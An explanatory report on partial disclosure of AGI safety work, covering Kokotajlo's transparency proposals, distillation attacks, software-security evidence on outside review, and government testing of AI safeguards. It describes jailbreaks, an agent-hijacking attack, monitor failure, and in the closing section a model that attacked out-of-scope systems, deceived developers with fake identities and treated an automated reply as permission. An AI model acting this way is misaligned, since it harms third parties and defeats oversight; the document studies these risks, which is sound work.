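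Some of these people have since changed their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project turned against secrecy. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to release nothing until it had built a superhuman AI. But in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. Yudkowsky gave up on the closed project. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he said a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building a lethal AGI "3 months or 2 years later". Two years was the lead he had called adequate in 2017. By 2025, he and MIRI were campaigning for an international ban on building such systems, in secret or in the open.

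## The case for disclosing some things to some people

Bostrom and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs AI Futures Project, both want outsiders to examine an AGI project's safety work without getting everything they would need to copy the system. Bostrom reached this view by considering what effects each kind of openness would have. Kokotajlo previously favored secrecy.

### Goals, capabilities and code

Bostrom generally welcomes openness about a project's values, goals and governance. It helps projects whose goals appeal to many people, and it may build trust between rivals. He wants projects to share their safety methods too, and to let outsiders do safety research, as long as this doesn't reveal too much sensitive information.

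Bostrom thinks that if people know what AI can do and what its builders expect next, they can prepare for it and fund safety work when it is needed, but that the same knowledge may make a race worse. A project could tell only the audiences it thinks will respond well. Bostrom imagines technocrats defending this by pointing to Europe's disputes over genetically modified crops, and supporters of direct democracy replying that the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, chief executives and officials. He doesn't say which side is right, which leaves open who should be told about capabilities.

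Whether a project should publish its science and code depends on timing, because publishing early does little harm but publishing near the end of development shrinks the leader's lead. A project could therefore publish openly at first and stop later.

But a project that plans to close later can't use its openness as a promise to share the benefits of AGI. Rivals who believed such a promise could slow down without missing out on those benefits. But if they know the project could publish for ten years and then keep the AGI to itself, they have no reason to slow down. To make the promise believable, the project would have to make closing very difficult, and then it couldn't close when its code became dangerous. Bostrom mentions other ways to give rivals a stake in each other's success, such as owning each other's shares. A company that owns a tenth of its rival gains from the rival's AGI without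 seeing any of the code.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested publishing the objective function, which defines the system's goal, while withholding the code that achieves it. The public could then check whether the objective represents society's values. This check is less useful for a trained network, because the objective shows only what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what the network learned. Outsiders could object to a bad objective, but they could easily miss a flaw that arose while the network was learning a good one.

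### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would cause an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AGI to seize power. The best protection seemed to be for good people to build AGI first. In AI Futures Project's 2025 post on secret training, he explains why he changed his mind. The race is happening anyway, and he expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI whether or not the American public does. He had also underestimated how strongly even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. And his view of openness had been too simple, since there are many options between publishing the weights and telling nobody anything.

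He guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, while they used the system to automate their research and build stronger systems. They would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a forced shutdown. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

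However, Kokotajlo expects even leaders with bad intentions to tell the White House. A president who first learns about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knows will probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The few dozen people judging whether the AI is trustworthy would then report to a similarly small group of executives and officials. That group would have to decide, for example, whether to spend a lot of time and money retraining a model so that people could monitor its thoughts, even though it already seems to be behaving well.

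Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with a superhuman AI that it wrongly believes is safe. Some flaws lead an AI to stop people from finding and correcting them. Once the AI is more capable than its builders and has access to their systems, one such flaw could be catastrophic, and he expects several such flaws in a hurried project. He points out that SpaceX's new rockets still blow up, even though the company understands them far better than anyone understands a neural network.

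He proposes that companies commit themselves to four things, or that governments require them:

- Once its models reach a set score on certain tests, the company publishes the best results of its internal models on every capability that matters.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get heavily monitored access to every model the company uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments.
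- Employees can criticise the safety case in public without asking the company first.

He also wants chief executives to declare that building AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He is less confident about these policies than about the danger.

Kokotajlo had proposed a milder version with Dean Ball, a policy analyst, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, but agreed that the public knew too little about what companies were building. They wanted companies to announce when a model first reached a major new capability, without revealing how it was achieved. A company could report this through a government institute that kept the company's name secret. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models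 to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from unintended. Kokotajlo and Ball also proposed public safety cases, with sensitive parts removed, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

Both proposals cover models that a company has not released. Anthropic's proposed transparency rules would instead require a company to publish its documentation when it deploys a new model. If a company used an AGI internally for nine months before deploying it, the documentation could come out after the most important decisions had been made.

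### What the extra brainpower rests on

Kokotajlo's guess of 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower includes people using the models for safety research as well as people looking for flaws. He gives no calculation, but his other numbers allow a rough one. If "a few dozen" insiders means 36, then ten thousand outsiders each spending a twentieth of their time on the work would equal 500 full-time people, or about 14 times the inside team. Working full time, they would equal about 280 times the inside team. The top of his range would need 36,000 full-time people, so it depends on many others reading the public safety case or on outsiders getting a lot of work out of the AI itself.

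*Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that giving outside safety groups the same models as insiders might be worth more than making those groups ten times larger. It uses a forecast in which the best internal model of February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model six months older speeds it up only 3.3-fold. Insiders would work about 25 times as fast as outsiders with the older model. The post warns that this probably overstates the gap, since AI will help less with much of what outsiders do. Even so, a large group of outsiders with an old model could contribute less than its size suggests, so Kokotajlo has good reason to insist on access to *every* internal model.

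The number of flaws found also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of reviewers, as the earlier calculation showed. Ten thousand academics probably share fewer blind spots than 36 colleagues do, but nobody knows how many fewer.

### What reviewers need and thieves want

Partial disclosure makes sense only if reviewers can do their work without access to the things a thief most wants. They can plausibly do without the weights, since they can learn a lot by questioning the model and reading the argument that it is safe. It is less clear whether they can do without the other items.

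Kokotajlo thinks publishing a safety case would do little to speed up rivals. That is probably true of the reasoning, but less true of the evidence. If a company claims that its model won't deceive people because of how it was trained, a reviewer needs to know how it was trained, which a rival would also want to know. Ball and Kokotajlo would let companies remove such details, but any mistake may be in the details removed. So outsiders can find bad reasoning in a published safety case, but a smaller group may need to see the full version to check the evidence.

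Rivals can learn from a published capability score that something is possible, which can help them decide what to try. In the comment thread of the AI Futures Project post, one critic argued that Kokotajlo's measures would speed up other companies a lot by pointing them in the right research direction and helping them attract investment. Another commenter thought the remaining obstacles, such as memory and longer tasks, were already well known, so rivals could guess what a leader had solved. Anonymous reporting would make it harder to know whom to raid or rob, but rivals would still learn that somebody had succeeded. A score does little to help reviewers find a flaw. It is mainly useful for letting the public and the government know that there is something to review.

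Outsiders with monitored access to a model can learn from its answers by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ten thousand reviewers would produce about as many if each ran 1,600 exchanges, which is not many for automated testing. But a rival would have to obtain these exchanges. If 1% of the reviewers passed on everything, the rival would have 160,000 exchanges, about 1% of what those companies collected, though from a model that nobody else could use.

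It is unclear how much this would help the rival. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation significantly shortens the development of a leading model. A Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities but can pass selected skills to a smaller model. Either way, sharing a model's answers is much safer than sharing its weights.

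Defenders of Kokotajlo's plan replied in the thread that the company could monitor reviewers and limit how much they used the model. The critic agreed that this could work against misuse, especially if people read about 0.1% of the transcripts, which would be 16,000 for every 16 million exchanges. But monitoring can't stop a reviewer from selling transcripts later. Foreign buyers already pay for conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

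Some defences against distillation would also spoil the review. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use as a warning sign, but a reviewer who runs automated tests overnight would show much the same pattern. The American agencies suggest that companies quietly send suspects to a weaker model or alter the answers they get. A reviewer mistaken for a suspect would then unknowingly report on the wrong model or on altered answers. Filters against misuse cause a similar problem. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* said that filters meant to prevent cyberattacks had been a "huge issue" for their group's safety research.

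Asking questions may not be enough, either. Another commenter on that post thought that AI researchers need to retrain the model and inspect its internal workings, and conceded that retraining access could leak some of the company's methods. The commenter thought the risk need not rise much if far fewer outsiders than employees had such access, say a fifth as many. At that ratio, ten thousand outsiders could have access only if fifty thousand employees did too. Kokotajlo's plan therefore works better for letting outsiders question a model than for letting them retrain or inspect it.

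**Criticism by staff.** Employees already know the project's secrets, so they can criticize it without the company sharing those secrets with anyone new. They may still reveal a method while explaining why it fails, and under Kokotajlo's plan nobody at the company would check their posts first. The whistleblower protection that Ball and Kokotajlo propose is narrower than this freedom to speak. It follows the vetoed California bill, which covers reports of lawbreaking and extreme risks, so an employee who merely found the safety case unconvincing might not be protected.

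### Tame reviewers

People who favour full openness can object that a company will choose reviewers who cause it no trouble. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post predicted that a self-selected elite would be able to use the technology almost without restraint and would choose successors who agreed with it.

Even reviewers who weren't chosen for their caution may become cautious without being told to, because they need the company's permission to continue. In an informal discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, people asked whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could complain publicly if a company gave it too little access. Someone who develops METR's testing methods guessed that it would usually wait until the model's release to complain, but would tell the government if the lack of access left an imminent catastrophe possible. The same person said that METR kept editorial control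 over its work but wasn't very adversarial with companies from day to day. Another participant thought evaluators should keep quiet about special access, since companies don't want other groups asking for it too. Someone else was dismayed to see safety researchers making the companies' arguments for them.

Kokotajlo's plan has some protection against this. Ten thousand people are harder to select for loyalty than ten, anyone can criticize the published safety case, and employees are free to say if it leaves something out. But a company that offers access voluntarily can withdraw it, much as Bostrom's open project can stop being open, and the company has the strongest reason to do so when AGI arrives. A legal duty to provide access would make reviewers more independent, as long as the company didn't also decide who qualified. Kokotajlo hopes that even if the same few people still made the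 final decisions, they would hear a wider range of views first.

### Half-open and still racing

Defenders of secrecy object that even partial disclosure tells rivals that they are behind, which may be enough to make them hurry. Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already hurrying, and that disclosure will do less harm than project leaders claim because foreign spies will already have told their governments most of the information. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If foreign governments do know this much, secrecy mainly keeps the news from people at home who might have helped or objected.

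The critic in the comment thread pointed out that this reply doesn't cover other American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the United States. Disclosure might give these companies information they would otherwise lack. It might also do the most harm to companies that guard their secrets well, which may also be the ones that spend the most on safety.

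Another commenter replied that the case to consider is one where every company has to disclose, and argued that a closer race among American companies does harm only if companies with a bigger lead would have spent more on safety. The commenter also thought that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening, while outsiders could dismiss the rumours as hype until a credible source confirmed them. The critic found this fairly persuasive, but still put the chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety at between 2% and 20%.

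A disclosure rule for every American company would not bind a Chinese one, which could read the American disclosures and publish nothing. Kokotajlo's answer again depends on how much the Chinese government would have learned from spies anyway. He also thinks a serious slowdown requires an international agreement, which disclosure by one country can't provide.

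## What outside review finds in software and ciphers

Kokotajlo's ten thousand reviewers would be worth the risk of leaks only if they found flaws that the project's own staff had missed. Nobody can test this on an AGI yet, but software companies and cryptographers have decades of experience with outsiders looking for mistakes. The two maxims people usually cite from that experience are narrower than their reputation suggests.

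### Kerckhoffs and Linus

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised the designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works. Its security should then depend only on the key, a short secret that users can change if it leaks. An army can follow this design advice and still keep its cipher secret, and publishing a weak cipher doesn't make it strong. Cryptographers now prefer published ciphers because the best evidence that a cipher is secure without secrecy is that many experts have tried and failed to break it. The Advanced Encryption Standard came out of a public contest in which rival teams spent years attacking each other's designs.

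An AGI project could apply Kerckhoffs's principle to its safety case, which should still hold if a hostile reader gets a copy. The principle helps less with the weights. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but a project would have to train a new model to replace stolen weights, and the thief would still have the old one.

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called this "Linus's law" after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. In a longer, more careful version, quoted by Meneely in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), Raymond wrote that if enough people test a program and help to write it, they will quickly pin down almost every problem, and somebody will see how to fix it. This claim is about people who already use and change the program, and Raymond doesn't say that publishing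 the code will attract them.

The law also applies better to ordinary bugs than to security holes. Users complain when a program crashes, but a security hole causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. In a 2015 paper (abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list of Meneely's work), Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities, meaning mistakes that an attacker can exploit, in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome. The two were only weakly related, and the files with the most bugs per line were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities per line. Developers who have fixed thousands of small faults in a project may therefore have learned little about its dangerous ones.

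### Many hands, many eyes

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used a log of who had changed which file in the roughly 15 months before a release of Red Hat's version of Linux, covering 557 developers and 10,454 files, and identified the files that later needed a security patch. *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely and Williams, 2008) describes the data.

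In Meneely and Williams's 2009 paper, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to be vulnerable than files changed by fewer. In Meneely's thesis, which uses a longer record of vulnerabilities, 44.4% of the files changed by nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. Even so, the files with nine or more developers made up less than a tenth of all vulnerable files. When Meneely and Williams repeated the study in 2010, adding the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable in all three projects.

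These results are weaker evidence against Linus's law than they seem, because they concern people who changed the code. Unlike people who only read a file, those who edit it can add a mistake, or even a deliberate backdoor like the one planted in the xz compression tool. More developers may also work on the most complicated files, which would have had more vulnerabilities anyway. Openness isn't the cause either, since Meneely and Williams cite a study that found a similar pattern in Microsoft's closed Windows Vista. One of their own results supports Raymond. Files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were more likely to be vulnerable, perhaps because the groups weren't sharing what they knew.

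Meneely and colleagues came closer to the question in a 2014 study of Chromium, because they counted reviewers. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviewers had missed. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size, though developers may ask more people to check code that already worries them. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in reviews that fixed earlier vulnerabilities. If that experience matters most, an AGI project will struggle to recruit suitable reviewers, because nobody has experience of fixing a fatal flaw in an AGI.

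Heartbleed is the best-known example of a flaw in code that anyone could read but hardly anyone did. OpenSSL is a free program that much of the internet uses for encryption. A version released in 2012 lacked a simple check, which let strangers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The mistake was publicly visible for two years before anyone reported it. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said of the serious holes turning up in open-source code that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus’ Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). Companies funded OpenSSL after Heartbleed, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in code that had been public all along. An AGI project that publishes its safety case but attracts no serious readers would likewise take on the risks of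 openness without getting any review.

### How long flaws last

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. Before releasing version 2.2, they audited the code extensively and repaired many holes. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied the system's vulnerabilities over the seven and a half years from the release of version 2.3 in May 1998. They merged reports from five sources and searched old copies of the code to find when each vulnerability first appeared and when it was fixed.

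Of the 140 vulnerabilities found, 87 (62%) had already been in version 2.3. Code from that version still made up at least 61% of the system at the end of the study, so it wasn't especially bad. But its vulnerabilities took a long time to remove. Their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years, and probably longer, because some were older than version 2.3 and nobody knows how many remained undiscovered.

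The typical old security hole in OpenBSD lasted 2.6 years, even though anyone could read the code and its developers were looking for such holes. That is longer than the two-year lead Yudkowsky wanted for an AGI project.

Finding and fixing flaws did seem to reduce the number left, though slowly. The developers fixed 55 of the 87 old vulnerabilities in the first seven half-year periods and 32 in the remaining eight. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was less hopeful. Its data for other systems could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, in which case years of patching would barely have reduced the number of flaws. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because a careful team was the most likely to show progress, so their result doesn't contradict Rescorla's for ordinary software. They also could not measure how hard people were looking,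 so reports may have fallen because fewer flaws were left or because people lost interest in searching.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became more secure as they aged, but newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code. An AGI project that keeps training new models may benefit little from this effect, since each new model can bring new flaws.

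### Paying strangers to look

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays to any outsider who reports a security hole. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the bounty programs for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties over three years, an average of under $1,200 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, spent about $570,000. SecurityWeek reported that such programs could be from two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts.

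Bounties are cheap partly because the company pays nothing to someone who searches for a month and finds nothing. A secret AGI project couldn't buy review on those terms, because even unsuccessful searchers would have seen the system and could leak what they saw.

Finifter and colleagues also found that Firefox had far more of the most serious vulnerabilities, which they attribute to a difference in the two browsers' design. A design that limits the damage from a mistake can improve safety more than having more people search for vulnerabilities, and a project can adopt such a design in secret.

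*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public bounty programs run through the company HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a program rose with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bug reports. In the earlier reviewer calculation, by contrast, each new reviewer helped less than the one before. But that calculation was about finding one particular flaw, whereas a bounty program counts every bug, and a large program has plenty to find. Buggy software may also attract more bug hunters. The data consist of rewards, so they may leave out everyone who looked and found nothing.

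Individual researchers reached a tenth bug in any one program about 1.4% as often as a first, but about 9% as often when bugs from all programs were counted together. The same people did better by moving to new software than by staying with the old. Maillart and colleagues theorize that each person's skills and habits lead them to try a particular set of things. Once they have tried those, they can't easily change their approach, but a newcomer will try different things. Part of the difference may be that new programs have easier bugs. The rate of discovery across the 35 programs was highest soon after launch and fell to about 40% of that level as the time since launch grew tenfold.

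Maillart and colleagues advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new researchers than into keeping those who have already done well. Someone guarding an AGI would instead advise keeping a small, trusted group that rarely changes. A project that followed Maillart's advice would regularly replace its reviewers, and each would leave knowing something about the system.

### Equal in an ideal world

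All this evidence concerns what reviewers find, but attackers can read open code too. The late Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and reviewers equally. He developed the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

His model starts with testing. Let ε be the chance that a single test triggers a particular bug. After *t* tests, nobody has found that bug with probability e^(−εt). Large programs have a few bugs that are easy to trigger and many that are very hard to trigger. Anderson argues that in a well-tested program their number at each value of ε is roughly k/ε, where *k* is smaller for better code. To get the chance that the next test fails, multiply the number of bugs at each ε by the chance that each is still there and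 the chance that the test triggers it, then add everything up:

failure rate = ∫ (k/ε) × e^(−εt) × ε dε = k/t

The two ε's cancel and the rest of the integral comes to 1/t. Doubling the testing therefore halves the failure rate, which fits an old engineering rule that a system needs about 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Suppose each bug is λ times harder to trigger without the source code. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. If the testers had the code and the attackers don't, the attackers succeed at a rate of k/(λt). But if the testers also lacked the code, they removed fewer bugs. Each bug now survives with probability e^(−εt/λ), the integral is λ times larger, and the attackers' rate returns to k/t. The two effects cancel because closing a system slows its attackers and its testers by the same factor.

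The same formula covers a case that Anderson doesn't work out, in which attackers have the code and testers don't. With λ = 4, *k* = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, the results are:

| Who has full access | Attackers' success rate | Average hours for an attacker to find a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | k/t | 10,000 |
| Neither | k/t | 10,000 |
| Testers only | k/(λt) | 40,000 |
| Attackers only | λk/t | 2,500 |

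People who want partial disclosure are aiming for the third row. They could end up in the fourth if a company only lets reviewers query the model and a spy steals the weights. In a fully secret project, the staff have full access, but there are fewer of them, so the project loses by having a smaller *t*.

Anderson points out that having many testers can make up for poor access. Tens of thousands of outside testers without the code will soon outdo a few dozen insiders with it, even if each insider is as effective as 100 outsiders (λ = 100). At that λ, Kokotajlo's ten thousand reviewers would be equivalent to 100 insiders if they worked full time, but only five if each gave a twentieth of their time.

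### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson showed that open and closed systems are equally safe under certain assumptions, but he did not claim that they are equally safe in practice. His result requires many independent bugs, people who search for them at random, and repairs as soon as anyone finds one. It also assumes the same amount of testing either way, whereas Raymond's followers mainly hope that opening the code will bring in more testers. Anderson thought the useful work was to find out which of these assumptions fail.

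**Slow repairs.** IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe software only the eighth time somebody reported it. Vendors delay patches because they cost money to test and ship, and customers delay installing them because a patch may break something. When a new method of attack is published, attackers can quickly check open code for places where it works, while closed code gives defenders some extra time. But secrecy also makes repairs easier to put off. Anderson knew vendors who kept quiet about bugs until television coverage forced them to act, and one that spent its whole grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame.

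For about 20 years, banks protected customers' PINs with special processors that few outsiders had studied. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. No attacks had appeared earlier because nobody was trying to find them. A secret AGI project could likewise have a clean record only because nobody has looked for its flaws.

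**Unmotivated testers.** Evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany, who couldn't get it legally, worked hard to break the system. Official checks can also miss common flaws. In a 2010 study, Ben Smith, Meneely and colleagues attacked two electronic health record systems, one proprietary and one open-source, and exploited a range of common vulnerabilities that the most widely used certification tests would not have detected.

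**Very rare bugs.** Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one after about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses. This favours attackers whether the system is open or closed.

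An AGI system might instead have only one fatal flaw. There would then be too few bugs for averages to be meaningful, and the project couldn't tell from its success at finding other flaws whether it had found that one.

### When the reviewers are machines

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems including Google's Big Sleep and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview began finding large numbers of software flaws. A secret project can now run thousands of copies of a model on its own computers to examine its code, without telling anyone the code exists. An attacker can examine any code they can read or steal in the same way.

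Suppose machines let both sides test M times as fast. The project has then done Mt tests instead of t, while the attackers make M attempts in the time that one used to take. Their success rate is M × k/(Mt), which is k/t, as before. Anderson's symmetry therefore holds if both sides have the machines, but not if one side gets them first. While only the project has them, the attackers' rate falls to k/(Mt). A project close to AGI will probably have the best bug-finder for a few months, and could use it on its own code before anybody else has one as good. Outsiders who maintain old software without such a model may face attackers who have one. OpenBSD's experience suggests that careful people can miss holes for years, and a machine could find those holes for whoever runs it.

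The assumption that flaws are repaired immediately matters more here. If machines report flaws faster than people can confirm and fix them, anyone who steals the backlog or runs a similar machine can use the unfixed flaws to break in. The number of flaws a model reports is therefore a poor measure of how much it improves security. Somebody still has to check that each flaw is real, write a patch that works, and get people to install it. About 7% of the security fixes that researchers have examined in open-source projects did not completely fix the flaw.

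Machine reviewers weaken one argument for outside review, because a project no longer needs thousands of strangers to search its ordinary code for bugs. They are less able to provide the variety that newcomers bring to bounty programs. Anderson notes that after one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second person will quickly find more bugs. A thousand copies of one model may be more like one tester working for a long time than a thousand different testers. Using models from several companies would help, but the project would have to get copies it could run itself or show its code to competitors. The most important flaws may also be in the trained model, which has no lines of code to read.

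### No second version

Almost all the discovery and repair in these studies happened after release. Software is as safe as it is largely because people can correct it after it fails. OpenBSD shipped with at least 87 vulnerabilities, which its developers fixed as they learned about them while the system was in use. Bounty hunters usually work on products that already have customers. Even Heartbleed, which exposed passwords and keys across the internet, was resolved by patching the software and changing many passwords.

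There is some doubt about how much even this helps. Anderson describes Rescorla's argument that announcing and fixing vulnerabilities may do net harm if they are numerous and unrelated. Each patch removes only one of many holes, while anyone who hasn't installed it becomes easy to attack. The kind of AGI flaw that Kokotajlo fears may be impossible to repair later, so software companies' years of successful patching are weak evidence of how often reviewers would find such a flaw in time.

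Anderson's formula gives a rough idea of how much testing that might take. If a project wants at most a 0.1% chance that its system fails during its first year of use, then with *k* = 1 it needs a thousand years of testing. A thousand copies of the system could complete that in one year, but only if the tests resembled real use and a fatal failure during testing did no harm. An operating system can meet both conditions fairly easily, since it doesn't detect that it is being tested and a crash in the laboratory hurts nobody.

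## What outside review finds in AI systems

AI systems don't reliably meet either condition. Some models notice that they are being tested, and in several tests in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) got into the systems of real organisations. Outsiders have still tested the leading companies' models since at least 2024, and their results are the closest available evidence of what reviewers of an AGI might find.

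Planted flaws would give the clearest evidence, because whoever plants a flaw knows whether reviewers have found it. Teams at Anthropic tracked down a planted fault in a trained network, which shows that this kind of review can succeed. But those teams knew that something was wrong, and their colleagues had chosen the fault. Reviewers of an AGI won't know whether there is anything to find. Most of the other evidence concerns flaws that nobody planted, so nobody can count the ones that every reviewer missed.

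### Holes in the safeguards

Most flaws that outsiders have reported are in the safeguards around a model. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers to detect and block harmful conversations. A "jailbreak" gets around these protections, and a universal jailbreak works on dangerous requests in general.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this testing. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control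 the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI nearly dismissed these two vulnerabilities. The attack required expertise in both computer security and AI agents, and CAISI's team included specialists in both fields. Ten more specialists in ordinary software might have found the same vulnerabilities and reached the same initial conclusion.

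Over the summer of 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers or correcting how it enforced its rules. OpenAI's other testing of these protections was extensive and included more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which one universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to remove a whole class of weakness instead of patching only that one.

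The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and they naturally describe flaws they have already fixed. The institutes also cooperate with the companies. AISI says that part of its purpose is to help developers strengthen their systems, and NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, repeats the companies' claim that the tests led to concrete improvements. Still, a company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own product, so the findings are probably real, though it is harder to judge what share of all the flaws they represent.

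Repeated testing seems to make vulnerabilities harder to find. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the British government's science department (DSIT), says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

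Companies also offer the public bounties for finding holes in their safeguards. Anthropic says these bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge. This is an impression Anthropic has not measured, but it fits what Maillart and colleagues found about newcomers to software bounties. A few outsiders can also criticise the whole design. FAR.AI, a research group, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. It also pointed out that the product relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so if the monitor failed, the other safeguards could fail too. A reader of a safety case might make the same criticism without using the model.

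### What the finders could see

In 2024 researchers were debating whether auditors could rely on "black-box" access, which means sending a system questions and examining its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that they could not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called black-box access the necessary minimum and valued it because an auditor can easily question a system repeatedly, the answers show how that particular system behaves, and the company takes less risk than it would by giving deeper access. The paper left open when an auditor needs more.

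The 2025 tests partly answer that question, because both companies listed what they had shared with the institutes and said it had helped.

| What the company shared | How it helped the testers | What a leak could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model with protections removed | They could develop an attack on the bare model, then adapt it to each layer of defence | A capable model that refuses very little |
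| Prototypes of safeguards | They could find weaknesses before release | Time to prepare |
| Classifier scores, or the written reasoning of a monitoring model | They could see how close an attack had come to working | A guide to avoiding detection |
| Documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses | They could aim their search | A list of places to start |

Neither company's list includes the model's weights. A company can therefore give reviewers much more than answers to their questions without handing over the whole model, and the institutes found serious vulnerabilities with this kind of access. But almost everything in the table would be harmful in the wrong hands.

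OpenAI notes that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to discover without the same access. These failures matter more to an AGI project than to a company worried only about its customers, because a misaligned model working inside the project may know more about the safeguards than any customer does.

All of this concerns people who misuse a model. It is much less useful for finding out whether a model has harmful aims of its own. The exercise with the planted fault is more relevant to that question, and the interpretability tools that helped there require access to the network's internals.

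### Out of bounds

In September 2026 AISI reported a flaw in the behavior of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's public release, AISI had tested in a simulation whether it would attack software that its instructions did not cover. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

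AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

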